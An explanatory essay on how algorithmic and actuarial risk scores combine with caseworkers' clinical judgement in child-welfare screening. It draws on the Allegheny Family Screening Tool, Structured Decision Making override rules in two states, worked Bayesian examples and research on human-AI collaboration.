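# How algorithmic risk scores can add uncertainty to caseworkers' decisions

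## Clinical judgement, risk scores and the claim that they conflict

When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, staff at a child-welfare agency can close the report, investigate the family, offer help, or ask a court to remove the child. For a long time they relied on clinical judgement alone, meaning their own assessment of a case based on training, experience, interviews and the particulars of the family. Since the 1980s many agencies have also used risk scores. A risk score is a number that a formula computes from recorded facts to rank or estimate how likely a specific future event is, such as a second report of abuse.

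Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that algorithms meant to aid child-welfare decisions had "increased uncertainty and led to unreliable decisions", because caseworkers had to translate information from two different assessments. Agencies had hoped that scores would make decisions more consistent and more accurate. Before testing the researchers' claim, it helps to know where in a case the score appears and what kind of score it is.

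### From the hotline call to a possible removal

The Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, described how it handles hotline calls in an April 2024 review of research on its own risk-scoring tool. A call screener takes the call and turns it into a referral, the agency's term for a report of possible abuse or neglect. The screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds any other household members, and matches the names to the county's data warehouse. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), in use since 2016, which gives a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

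The next step is to screen the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. Pennsylvania law leaves that choice to the county for one class of referral, called general protective services. A "high-risk protocol" sets the default to screen in if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16. A "low-risk protocol" sets the default to screen out if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Intake supervisors may override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. The county's call screening involves more than 80 decisions a day.

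Staff use clinical judgement both before and after the model produces a score. The screener first decides what to ask the caller and whom to count as part of the household, and the list of household members determines which records the model uses. Once a referral is screened in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so they base the home visit, the decision to open a case and any request for removal on what they learn from the family. A judge makes the final decision on removal. The score still affects these later stages indirectly because it influences which families get a visit.

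Other agencies bring in a score later. Structured Decision Making (SDM) is a set of forms from the Children's Research Center, an American research organisation. CEBC, a clearinghouse for evidence on child-welfare programmes, describes SDM as covering the major decisions from intake to reunification. Its risk assessment comes after the investigator has met the family, when the worker must choose between offering services and closing the case. The worker can raise the resulting risk level under override rules that differ between states.

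### Consensus forms, actuarial tools and predictive models

How a risk score relates to clinical judgement depends largely on how the agency arrives at a level of risk. A consensus-based form lists factors that experts agree are important, but nobody has to show that they predict anything. *Risk assessment in child welfare*, White and Walsh's 2006 review for the child-protection department of New South Wales, quotes one critic who called such a form "practice wisdom arranged neatly on a form". *Striking a Better Balance* (2009) describes one called CERAP, in which the worker answers 15 questions, writes a narrative, and then uses clinical judgement to tick "safe" or "unsafe". The Washington Risk Assessment Matrix has 37 items in seven domains, and workers rate the risk on a five-point scale (White and Walsh, 2006).

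An actuarial tool can look much the same on paper, but its items come from a study of past cases. Researchers identify the facts that were associated with later abuse or neglect, weight each by the strength of that association, and add up the weights to get a risk level. The SDM risk assessment has ten items for neglect and ten for physical or sexual abuse, and it places a family in one of four levels from low to very high. The worker still fills in the form, so clinical judgement affects the score. According to *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023), the approach dates from 1984, when Johnson and L'Esperance predicted with 74% accuracy which families would see physical abuse recur within two years.

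In a predictive risk model, a statistical or machine-learning program computes the score from administrative records, without the form. For the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), the developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and about 800 recorded features of each, such as earlier referrals. That version predicted both a new referral and removal from home. Later versions predict only removal, because a high score for re-referral could reflect things other than serious abuse. Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of the harm itself, and it depends partly on what agencies and courts decide.

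A worker cannot learn from any of these methods what will happen to a particular child. White and Walsh stress that actuarial tools sort families into groups, and that families in the "high" group are more likely to come back to the agency than families in the "low" group. They also report a complaint from 1990 that no system then in use defined its levels in numbers. A worker who reads "high risk" may not know whether the chance of further abuse is 10%, 30% or 80%.

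Actuarial tools are far more common than predictive models in the United States. According to Allegheny County's review, about two thirds of states use some version of the SDM risk tool, and most of the others have built their own structured checklists. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics and 11 were using it. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) were among the places with decision aids similar to Allegheny's. Illinois, however, had shut down its predictive programme in 2017. These figures are now between two and five years old, so they support only a rough picture for 2026, with structured forms in most states and predictive models in a minority.

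### Doubt, disagreement and error

Writers on risk scores use "uncertainty" to mean different things, which causes a good part of the argument over scores. It can mean doubt in one worker's mind, which a researcher would study by asking workers how sure they are, or by watching them hesitate and seek advice. It can mean disagreement between workers who face the same case, or between one worker's decisions on that case a month apart. This is a lack of reliability, which a researcher can measure by giving one file to several people. It can also mean error, when a judgement or score fails to match the outcome it is meant to predict. This is a lack of validity, and testing for it requires following families over time.

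Doubt, disagreement and error can move in opposite directions. An office that investigated every referral would be perfectly reliable but unable to tell dangerous homes from safe ones. A worker may also have no doubts and be wrong. White and Walsh cite the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's warning that people who rely on intuition tend to be overconfident in it. If the score and clinical judgement point such a worker to different decisions, the worker may become less sure and, for that reason, look again and decide better, in which case more doubt would go with less error. The sentence from Saxena and colleagues mentions both uncertainty, which most naturally means doubt, and unreliable decisions, which most naturally means disagreement, so evidence for one would not establish the other.

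### How workers decide without a score

Any harm that scores do has to be weighed against the flaws in the decisions that workers made before they had them. In 1996 Rossi, Schuerman and Budde found that judgements about children's safety varied significantly from worker to worker, even among recognised experts. Hall and colleagues conclude that, after decades of efforts to improve them, decisions remain unreliable and inconsistent. They point to a 2018 review that traced the differences to the worker, the organisation and the political climate as well as the case, though only the case ought to make a difference.

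According to Allegheny County, its hotline used no assessment tool before 2016. Screeners had to review relevant records but could not get through all of them efficiently, and different screeners made different decisions. By the county's figures, they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county appears to have sorted these old referrals by the score its model would have given them, so the figures measure how far screeners departed from the model, and those departures were mistakes only to the extent that the model was right.

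Studies that compare workers' ratings with later events avoid this circularity. In *Caseworker assessments of risk for recurrent maltreatment*, Dorsey, Mustillo and Farmer compared caseworkers' ratings with later reports to the agency and found them "only slightly better than guessing". The ratings were more accurate for low-risk families, but mainly because most families had no further report, so anyone who rated a family "low risk" would usually be right. Using a consensus form does not necessarily solve this problem, since poor reliability and validity are not uncommon in such forms, according to White and Walsh. Agencies have still relied on them, including in Ontario, which required a 23-item form across the province. Shlonsky, Black and Barber (2007) set out to test that form's reliability and validity in *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of a Consensus-Based, Child Welfare Risk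 Assessment*.

White and Walsh list habits of mind that would produce such results. People overlook how rare an event is, look for evidence that fits what they already believe, see connections between unrelated things, and give too much weight to whatever makes a case unusual. They are also slow to change their minds. In a 1999 study of 45 British inquiries into child abuse, Eileen Munro found that professionals held on to their first view of a family even as evidence against it accumulated.

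### The case for scores

The general argument for formulas is much older than child-welfare software and owes most to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared clinical with statistical prediction in health and behavioural settings. According to White and Walsh, the statistical method did as well as clinical judgement or better in about 95% of them. The figure includes ties, so it means that clinical judgement was rarely more accurate, not that formulas were more accurate 95% of the time. Even a handful of statistical factors was usually enough to do as well as clinical judgement. Part of the reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person's judgement can vary from day to day.

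In child protection, the central studies are by Christopher Baird, Dennis Wagner and their co-workers, who compared the reliability of actuarial and consensus-based systems in 1999 and their validity in 2000. Reviewers have generally taken these studies to favour actuarial tools. Hall and colleagues, for example, cite the 1999 study as evidence that these tools produce better agreement between raters. White and Walsh cite a separate 2005 comparison that found poor agreement and mixed validity for the Washington matrix, but high agreement and validity for the SDM risk assessment. However, the field relied heavily on research by interested parties. White and Walsh note that researchers employed by the Children's Research Center, which developed SDM, conducted some of the key studies of it. Risk assessment instruments are popular, but Allegheny County's review cites a 2022 scoping review that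 found very little research behind most of them.

Actuarial tools are usually said to be 70% to 80% accurate and clinical decisions 64%, but these figures sound better than they are because abuse is uncommon in the general population. White and Walsh reproduce an illustration by Parton, Thorpe and Wattam in which 100 of 1,000 families are abusive and a method classifies 80% of each group correctly. It identifies 80 abusive families, misses 20, and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 others. (The original illustration gives 200 false alarms because it takes 20% of all 1,000 families.) Fewer than a third of the flagged families are therefore abusive. A worker who called every family safe would be right 90% of the time but would protect no one. Screening a whole population is harder than sorting families who have already been reported, but the arithmetic shows why a good score can still be wrong about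 most of the families it flags.

Predictive models seem to improve on actuarial forms. In a California project that Allegheny County describes, researchers compared the 7% of children whom a new model ranked highest with an equally large group whom the SDM tool had rated very high risk. In the model's group, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of the SDM group. The model's group also had a higher share of children with three or more further referrals (29.5% against 12.7%) and with an allegation of abuse that an agency confirmed (33.0% against 12.8%). But the project that made this comparison also built the model, and agencies recorded or decided all of these outcomes. A model trained on an agency's records may be good at predicting what that agency will record or decide.

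These comparisons set scores against workers, but an agency that gives workers a score needs to know how well the two do together. A worker can know things that no formula includes. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, and anyone who visits him knows the prediction is wrong. In child protection the equivalent might be a threat to kill, which a tool can leave out because such threats are too rare to show up in the statistics. Most writers on the subject therefore want workers to use both the score and their own judgement, and the claim that the two conflict arises from that advice.

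### Where the claim comes from

Saxena and colleagues cite Craig Schwalbe's *Re-visioning risk assessment for human service decision making* (2004) and Shlonsky and Wagner's *The next step* (2005) for their 2021 sentence. An earlier version of the sentence appears in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020), which surveys 50 publications. The claim there is only that caseworkers who use SDM must translate information from clinical and algorithmic assessments, and that this leads to uncertainty and unreliable decisions. The only reference given is Shlonsky and Wagner. The 2021 version covers decision aids in general.

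Shlonsky and Wagner are a surprising source for the claim that clinical judgement and risk scores conflict. As White and Walsh present their argument, an agency has two separate jobs, to estimate the risk of future harm and to understand how a particular family functions. An actuarial tool should do the first. A worker should assess the family's strengths and needs, then translate the results of both assessments into a choice of services. White and Walsh quote a passage saying that, at that point, the actuarial estimate is "integrated with, and supplemented by, clinical judgement". On this reading, Shlonsky and Wagner recommend the translation step that Saxena and colleagues treat as the source of trouble.

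Wagner was also not a critic of SDM. *Risk Assessment Policy Paper* (Rycus and Hughes, 2003) lists him as research director of the Children's Research Center. Hall and colleagues cite the 2005 paper for nearly the opposite position, that algorithms are the next step towards consistency and fairness. The 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues also cites the paper a second time, for the view that caseworkers must rely on these tools to standardise decisions, especially where uncertainty is high. These accounts describe Shlonsky and Wagner's reasoning about how practice should run. None mentions a measurement of doubt, disagreement or error among workers who had both assessments.

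Schwalbe's 2004 article seems to be about whether workers use the tools at all. White and Walsh cite it to show that frontline staff may use a risk assessment to get around agency policy, or ignore it because they doubt its usefulness. Saxena and colleagues, in their 2020 review, cite it for a proposed remedy, which is to build models on the causes of harm so that workers would be more likely to adopt them. Getting workers to use a score is a problem for anyone who introduces one, but it is a different problem from the one in the 2021 sentence, because a score that a worker ignores can hardly make the worker's decision less reliable.

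Schwalbe came closer to the claim four years later, in *Strengthening the integration of actuarial risk assessment with clinical judgment*. He objected that comparing the accuracy of formulas and clinicians leaves out how a tool influences its users' deliberations. He also criticised SDM for supplementing an actuarial score with a separate assessment of needs, and proposed a revised version drawing on research into risk and resilience. The 2020 review relies on this article for its report that caseworkers constantly disagree with the SDM tool, to the point that they detest using it as intended.

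The idea has a plausible mechanism and a history of serious argument, but the sources cited for it do not show that it is true. Even constant disagreement between the tool and caseworkers would not show this, because reliability between workers would still be perfect if everyone in an office departed from the score in the same cases and for the same reasons.

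## Why a score and a judgement are hard to combine, with a worked example

The word "translate" in the claim by Saxena and colleagues covers several tasks. A worker who has both a score and an opinion of the family must work out what the score measures, what probability it represents, how much of the evidence behind it they have already considered, and how far it should change their opinion. A mistake in any of these can lead to a wrong decision. Two workers with the same opinion of a family can also end up disagreeing about it if they make different mistakes.

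### What the worker has to translate

The score and the screening decision are about different questions. The models in Colorado and Allegheny County estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, while a worker screening a referral has to decide whether the reported behaviour would count as abuse or neglect under state law. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, give examples from a Colorado county where the score and the law can point to different decisions. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history with the agency and therefore probably has a low score. A child with a long history will probably have a high score, but workers should not investigate if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it. Grimon and Mills also distinguish the level of risk from the benefit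 of one more investigation. A visit may achieve little for a high-risk family that already has a social worker, but a lot for one whose circumstances have just changed.

The scale from 1 to 20 is easy to misread. Developers rank children by their predicted chance of removal and divide the ranking into twenty equal groups, so a score of 15 means that a child ranks above at least 70% of the others, not that the chance of removal is 75%. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The last five steps add 34 percentage points, more than twice as much as the first fourteen. The same score can also mean different chances in different counties. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, a score of 20 meant a 35% chance (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk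 Scores?*). Both counties showed the percentage beside the score, but workers talked only about the score, and one called a 12 "very neutral".

Neither county's score includes the new allegation. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the text of incoming reports never reached the state's servers, so the developers could not use it. Most of that model's predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with the agency. The worker therefore has to consider the allegation as well as the score. A worker who assumes that the score already covers the allegation will give it too little weight, and could close a serious report about a family with no history because the score is low.

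Workers have often already seen the facts that the score does include. Grimon and Mills write that workers could look up nearly all the information in the model. In Douglas County, the team reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed both before opening the score, which came largely from the same history. A high score can then seem like a second opinion, even though much of it is based on facts the team has already discussed. The overlap varies by worker. For a screener who has had time to read only a few of the family's records, most of the information in the score is new.

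Agencies also tend not to specify how much the score should count. Douglas County told its teams to take the score into account in their final decision, and its training taught that no score required a particular action. In the other Colorado county, managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but trained them not to decide on the score alone. Allegheny County's high-risk and low-risk protocols set no default for the scores between them. Agencies have good reason not to fix a weight, because the right one depends on what the worker has learned from the caller and how much of that is already in the score, but this leaves each worker to choose a weight.

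### One referral, worked through

The referral and the multipliers in this example are invented, but the link between the score and the 14% chance of removal comes from the Colorado county. A teacher reports that a boy has a bruise and that his mother was drunk when she collected him. His score is 15, which corresponds to the 14% chance. The worker wants to know how likely removal is given both the score and the teacher's report.

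The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 14% chance gives odds of 0.14 / 0.86, or about 0.163. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is how many times more common such an allegation is among children who are later removed than among those with the same score who stay at home. If the worker estimates the ratio at three, the new odds are 0.163 × 3, or about 0.488, and the chance is 0.488 / 1.488, or about 33%.

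But suppose the worker chose three partly because this is the family's fourth report about drinking. The score already includes the earlier reports. If that history doubles the odds and the new allegation multiplies them by only 1.5, then the worker's three is 2 × 1.5, and only the 1.5 should be applied to the score. That gives odds of 0.244, or a chance of about 20%. By counting the family's history twice, the worker has overstated the risk by 13 percentage points, even though the facts and the score were correct.

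| How the worker reads the score and the allegation | Odds | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the score already covers the allegation | 0.163 | 14% |
| Adds only what is new in the allegation | 0.163 × 1.5 = 0.244 | 20% |
| Counts the family's history twice | 0.163 × 3 = 0.488 | 33% |
| Counts the history twice and reads 15 out of 20 as 75% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 90% |

Four workers could therefore have the same view of the family, see the same number on the screen, and reach estimates anywhere from 14% to 90%. Real workers do not multiply odds, and the example assumes the 14% is accurate, although the developers trained the model on referrals from 2010 to 2014. The worker would still have to decide whether the teacher's report meets the legal standard.

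### Double counting among radiologists

Economists have measured this kind of double counting in radiology, where a doctor and a computer program can estimate the same probability from the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. They worked with and without the program's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

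The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their distance from the specialists' opinion by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the program lacked, but failed to combine it with the program's predictions.

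The flat average concealed gains and losses. Predictions helped when the program put the chance of a condition near zero, and did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Someone who followed Bayes' rule with correct beliefs would not, on average, do worse with more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for each final estimate, using the logarithm of the odds:

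final log-odds = b × (evidence from the program) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the program's evidence added to their own. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the program's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. With b at 0.26, a prediction that, taken alone, should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a related paper on fact-checking, attributes such under-response more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of AI.

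Giving the program too little weight would not have made the radiologists less accurate, because they would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough. Double counting can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose the program gives a 30% chance of a rare condition. That is a warning on its own, but a radiologist who has already noticed a worrying shadow on the same image might have expected a much higher figure, and so should find 30% reassuring. In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, the correct revision was in the opposite direction from the one that ignored the overlap, and in those cases seeing the prediction made them less accurate. A score of 12 for a family with ten earlier reports could mislead a caseworker in the same way, because it is above the middle of the scale but may be lower than a family with that history would usually get.

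*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when double counting makes a prediction harmful. It defines overlap as the share of the program's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. If the overlap is low, even a person who double counts benefits from the prediction. If it is moderate, a weak program makes the person's decisions worse, but a strong enough one improves them. If it is high, showing the person the prediction is never the best option, and either the person or the program should decide alone. If this carries over to child welfare, a score should help a hurried screener most and could harm one who has read the whole file.

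The radiologists worked alone, stated probabilities, and used a program published in 2019, so the figures for b and d may not apply to a team of caseworkers with a legal standard to meet. The figures also describe a typical radiologist, but the weights varied from person to person, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the program's help. This variation matters as much for reliability as the average weights do.

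### When a score makes workers disagree more

Suppose that several workers rate their concern about the same family from 0 to 100, and that the score has been converted to that scale. Let S be the score, C a worker's own judgement and w the weight that the worker gives the score, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (adopt it). The final rating D is

D = wS + (1 − w)C

Everyone sees the same S, but C and w differ between workers. Disagreement is the variance of D, which is the square of its standard deviation (SD). If w and C vary independently of each other, it is

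Var(D) = Var(w)(S − mean C)² + E[(1 − w)²]Var(C)

where E means the average over workers. The second term is the disagreement that the workers started with, reduced because each gives up part of their own view. The first is the disagreement that the score adds. Workers who give it a lot of weight move further towards it than workers who give it little, and the distance between them grows with the gap between the score and the average judgement.

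If C has an SD of 10 points, and w has a mean of 0.3 and an SD of 0.2, the average of (1 − w)² is 0.7² + 0.2², or 0.53. If the score is 10 points from the average judgement, the variance is 4 + 53 = 57, and the SD falls from 10 to about 7.5. If the gap is 40 points, the variance is 64 + 53 = 117, and the SD rises to about 10.8. On these figures, a score brings workers' judgements closer together unless it is more than about 34 points from their average, in which case it spreads them further apart.

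The break-even gap also depends on how much the workers initially disagreed. If the SD of their own judgements were 5 rather than 10, a gap of only 17 points would be enough for the score to add disagreement. So a surprising score is most likely to divide a team that had agreed. The added disagreement comes from differences in the weight workers give the score. If they all gave it a weight of exactly 0.3, an initial SD of 10 would fall to 7 whatever the gap.

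Laboratory studies give some idea of whether these weights are realistic. Researchers ask people for an estimate, show them advice and let them revise. The weight, w, is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that people move. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisers described as low in quality, 37% for neutral advisers and 48% for good ones. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in an experiment with 69 participants. Compared with these results, a mean of 0.3 is a little low. A mean of 0.4 would raise the break-even gap to about 39 points.

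The spread of the weights matters more, and 0.2 may be too small a value for it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People usually compromised between their own estimate and the advice, but they often ignored the advice outright, and the mix of the two varied greatly between people and between studies. If half the workers in an office ignored the score and the other half gave it a weight of 0.6, the mean weight would still be 0.3, but the break-even gap would fall to about 22 points. At a gap of 40 points, the SD would be about 14.

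The formula's weakest assumption is that w is independent of C. Ilan Yaniv of the Hebrew University found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discounted it more. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt) later reported six experiments in which people gave little weight to advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. If all the workers dismiss a score that is far from their own view, they disagree as much as they did before seeing it, and the formula overstates the harm. But if the workers nearest to the score follow it while the others dismiss it, the two groups move further apart than the formula predicts.

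The formula also assumes that everyone converts the score to the 0-to-100 scale in the same way, which the table above gives reason to doubt. It leaves out discussion, although the Colorado teams decide together. And since the decision is whether to screen in or screen out, a wider spread of ratings affects it only when some of them cross the threshold.

### Whether the combination is more accurate

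An agency could remove the added disagreement by telling everyone to use the same weight, but this might make decisions less accurate. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's with a constant weight, whether or not they knew something important that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that the score leaves out the new allegation could depart from the score mainly because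 of what the allegation adds.

Across many tasks, people helped by a program do better than people alone, but usually worse than either the person or the program alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.23. When people had to choose between fixed options, as a call screener does, the shortfall was 0.27.

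The outcome depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns, with the same interface and a program that was 73% accurate in each task. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the program. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the program, which was still less accurate than accepting every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the program at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it.

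*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone. The 2024 figures are the better guide to risk scores, because *AutoAnalysis* excludes simple predictive models. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so the averages can't predict what will happen in a particular agency.

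These averages count against the idea that reconciling a score with clinical judgement generally makes decisions worse. If the law requires a worker to decide, the agency cannot rely on the score alone, so the relevant comparison is between workers with a score and workers without one, and workers with a score do better. Whether a score or a worker is better alone also depends on the question. A score may well be more accurate than a worker about removal within two years, but it cannot show whether tonight's call describes abuse, because it does not include anything the caller said.

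## One actuarial tool under two states' override rules

An agency that gives its workers a risk score also needs a rule for cases in which the score and clinical judgement point to different decisions. Two American states wrote nearly opposite rules for the same actuarial tool, the Structured Decision Making (SDM) risk assessment. Emily Bosk, a social-work researcher, interviewed child-protection staff in both states, which she calls State A and State B in *All Unhappy Families* (2015) to protect the interviewees' identities. In State A, the law required workers to base decisions on the tool, and they could raise a family's risk level but not lower it. In State B, workers had to complete the form, but policy left open how much it should count.

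### How answers become a risk level

The items in the SDM risk assessment vary by state, but the format is the same. In State A's version, the worker answers one list of questions about neglect and another about abuse, and a computer adds up the points for each. A parent's mental health problem adds one point. A harmful relationship adds one point for a single violent incident and two for several. If either caregiver suffered abuse or neglect as a child, the abuse total rises by two. Other items cover the number and ages of the children and the number of earlier complaints, including those the agency never confirmed. The higher of the two totals sets the risk level (low, moderate, high or intensive), so a family with 3 points for abuse and 6 for neglect has a score of 6.

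The form never adds the two lists' totals together, so although domestic violence appears on both lists, only one of the two entries can affect the final score. This weakens a common complaint that workers made to Bosk, and that Bosk agrees with, that domestic violence counts twice. Items on the same list do add up, however. One worker, Ashley, described families that were already near the top of the scale because they had four children, one of them young, and a neighbour who kept making false reports.

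An override changes the level that the points produce. A policy override applies automatically when a case meets a condition on a fixed list. In State A, it raises the level to intensive if, for example, a sibling has died from abuse or neglect by the same caregiver, or a child under two has a serious non-accidental injury. A discretionary override is based on the worker's judgement. It needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval, and in State A it can only raise the level.

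Policy overrides make sense even if they do not improve prediction. The points reflect how likely further abuse or neglect is, not how severe it would be, and a state may want to act even when the chance of a child's death is small. Discretionary overrides are harder to defend on this ground, because workers can use them whenever they think the form's risk level is wrong.

### What the strict rule did in State A

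In State A, the investigator, not the risk assessment, decides whether the evidence makes it more likely than not that abuse or neglect took place. If it does, the agency confirms the complaint, and the risk level largely determines what happens next.

| Risk level | Case category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate | III | Services in the community |
| High | II | Required services from the agency, and the caregiver's name on a state registry |
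| Intensive | I | The registry, and a request for a court to remove the children |

Employers can search the registry, and people on it cannot hold jobs that involve contact with children or go on their own children's school trips. An estimate of what caregivers may do therefore helps determine the penalty for what they have done. Two parents who hit a child in the same way could face different consequences because one has more children. Bosk argues that the risk level had become a substitute for the seriousness of the current case. Shlonsky and Wagner instead recommended using the estimate to help workers choose services.

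Bosk interviewed 35 front-line workers from three State A offices, for more than 70 hours in all. The workers, who had volunteered for the study, described a recent neglect case, a difficult one and one in which they had felt confident. They then went through the SDM forms for these cases.

Eleven of the 35 said they made their own decision and treated the form as paperwork. If the level did not fit the decision, they could change their answers. A worker whom Bosk calls Matt said the form's level matched his own judgment 99.9% of the time. When it did not, he might go through the form again and conclude that something he had recorded was "not that big of a problem". William said he disagreed with the level in about 60% of cases. He considered the form invalid and thought it his duty to make the result reflect what he had seen. Both figures are estimates from memory, but differences between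 the families can't easily explain the gap. Workers who know the form well may get the level they expect because they answer with that level in mind.

They could do so because many of the items need interpretation. William pointed out that one worker might say a parent who has completed treatment still has a substance abuse problem, while another would disagree. Jackie said she thought about the registry when she filled in the form. She felt she could answer the domestic violence question either way if a woman's former husband had beaten her but her current relationship was peaceful. Although workers like her could not lower a risk level directly, they could change the answers that produced it.

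The other 24 workers entered the facts as they understood them and accepted the result, though eleven of them disliked having to. Jade had to put a mother on the registry, although Jade would have preferred to offer services and close the case. The mother had four children, one with serious mental health problems. She had been raped as a child, and her husband had been violent towards her. She worked with children, so the listing put her job at risk. Casey had to take a mother of three to court although the mother was already going to counselling and accepting help to leave a violent partner. When Angela got a risk level she thought was too high, she went back over the form to see whether she had clicked the wrong button.

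The remaining 13 welcomed the rule. LaTonya could tell families that the category came from a computer and had nothing to do with whether she liked them. Others were relieved not to be solely responsible for a decision that could break up a family.

The score seems to have left few of these workers unsure what to do. The 11 who changed their answers trusted their own view, and the 13 who welcomed the form trusted the score. Jade, Casey and Angela were unhappy with particular decisions but knew what the rule required. The strict rule probably reduced workers' doubt, if it affected it at all.

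The tool could still have led to disagreement between workers, because a family's place on the registry might depend on whether its worker was willing to adjust the form. Those who adjusted it were more often white men or people with long experience, while those who followed it were more often women from ethnic minorities or people new to the job. The sample included only six white men, so a larger study is needed to test this pattern. In *The Goldilocks Problem*, Bosk (2017) judged State A's approach "largely effective" at standardising procedures, although a third of the workers ignored the policy. But nobody gave the same file to several workers, so the interviews cannot show whether families with the same facts got the same outcome, or whether they did so more often before the tool was introduced.

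The strict rule also led workers to use clinical judgement earlier, when deciding whether to confirm a complaint. The risk level had consequences only if the agency confirmed the complaint, so workers who would not alter an answer on the form could protect a family by not confirming it. Keisha, who trusted the form, found a home with rubbish piled five feet high in every room. She had grounds to confirm neglect but did not think the two children had anywhere else to go. With her supervisor's permission, she kept the investigation open for six months and helped the mother clear the house. Angela found five beds for a mother who had left a violent husband, and recommended closing the case although there was enough evidence to open it. Such decisions may have been good for these families, but Bosk warns that workers trying to keep families off the registry may leave real abuse or neglect unconfirmed.

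Some supervisors applied the tool more broadly than the law required. Dorothy thought one case should not be opened, but her supervisor told her to rely on the system because the form showed so many risk factors. Under State A's policy, the risk level decided the category of a confirmed case, not whether to confirm it.

### What the loose rule did in State B

State B required social services to use evidence-based practices but did not require SDM by law. Its handbook instructed investigators to complete the risk assessment, speak to other people who knew the family, and discuss all the facts with a supervisor before deciding. It did not explain what to do if the risk level conflicted with the investigator's judgment.

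Most of the 31 workers and supervisors whom Bosk interviewed there said the tool had little or no influence on their decisions. Most did not mention it when she asked them to describe how they handled a neglect case. They filled it in near the end because they could not sign off a case on the computer without it. One investigator, Felicia, said that about half of her current cases had a low risk level but the agency was staying involved anyway. Another worker, Beth, had never had a supervisor question a completed form. A supervisor named Agnes said that she did not have time to review the forms, and that doing so might well change the direction of some cases.

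Workers in State B could also take difficult cases to specialists in trauma or domestic violence, and a team of doctors, social workers and psychologists regularly reviewed cases of physical abuse. A few people did use the SDM tools as their developers intended. One supervisor, Natasha, used them when she thought a worker was deciding based on emotion, or when colleagues disagreed.

The loose rule gave workers little reason to change their answers, since the score rarely mattered. It also left decisions to workers and supervisors, whose inconsistency was the reason for introducing the tool. Bosk did not measure how consistent State B's decisions were, but the form cannot have made them more consistent, because nobody consulted it.

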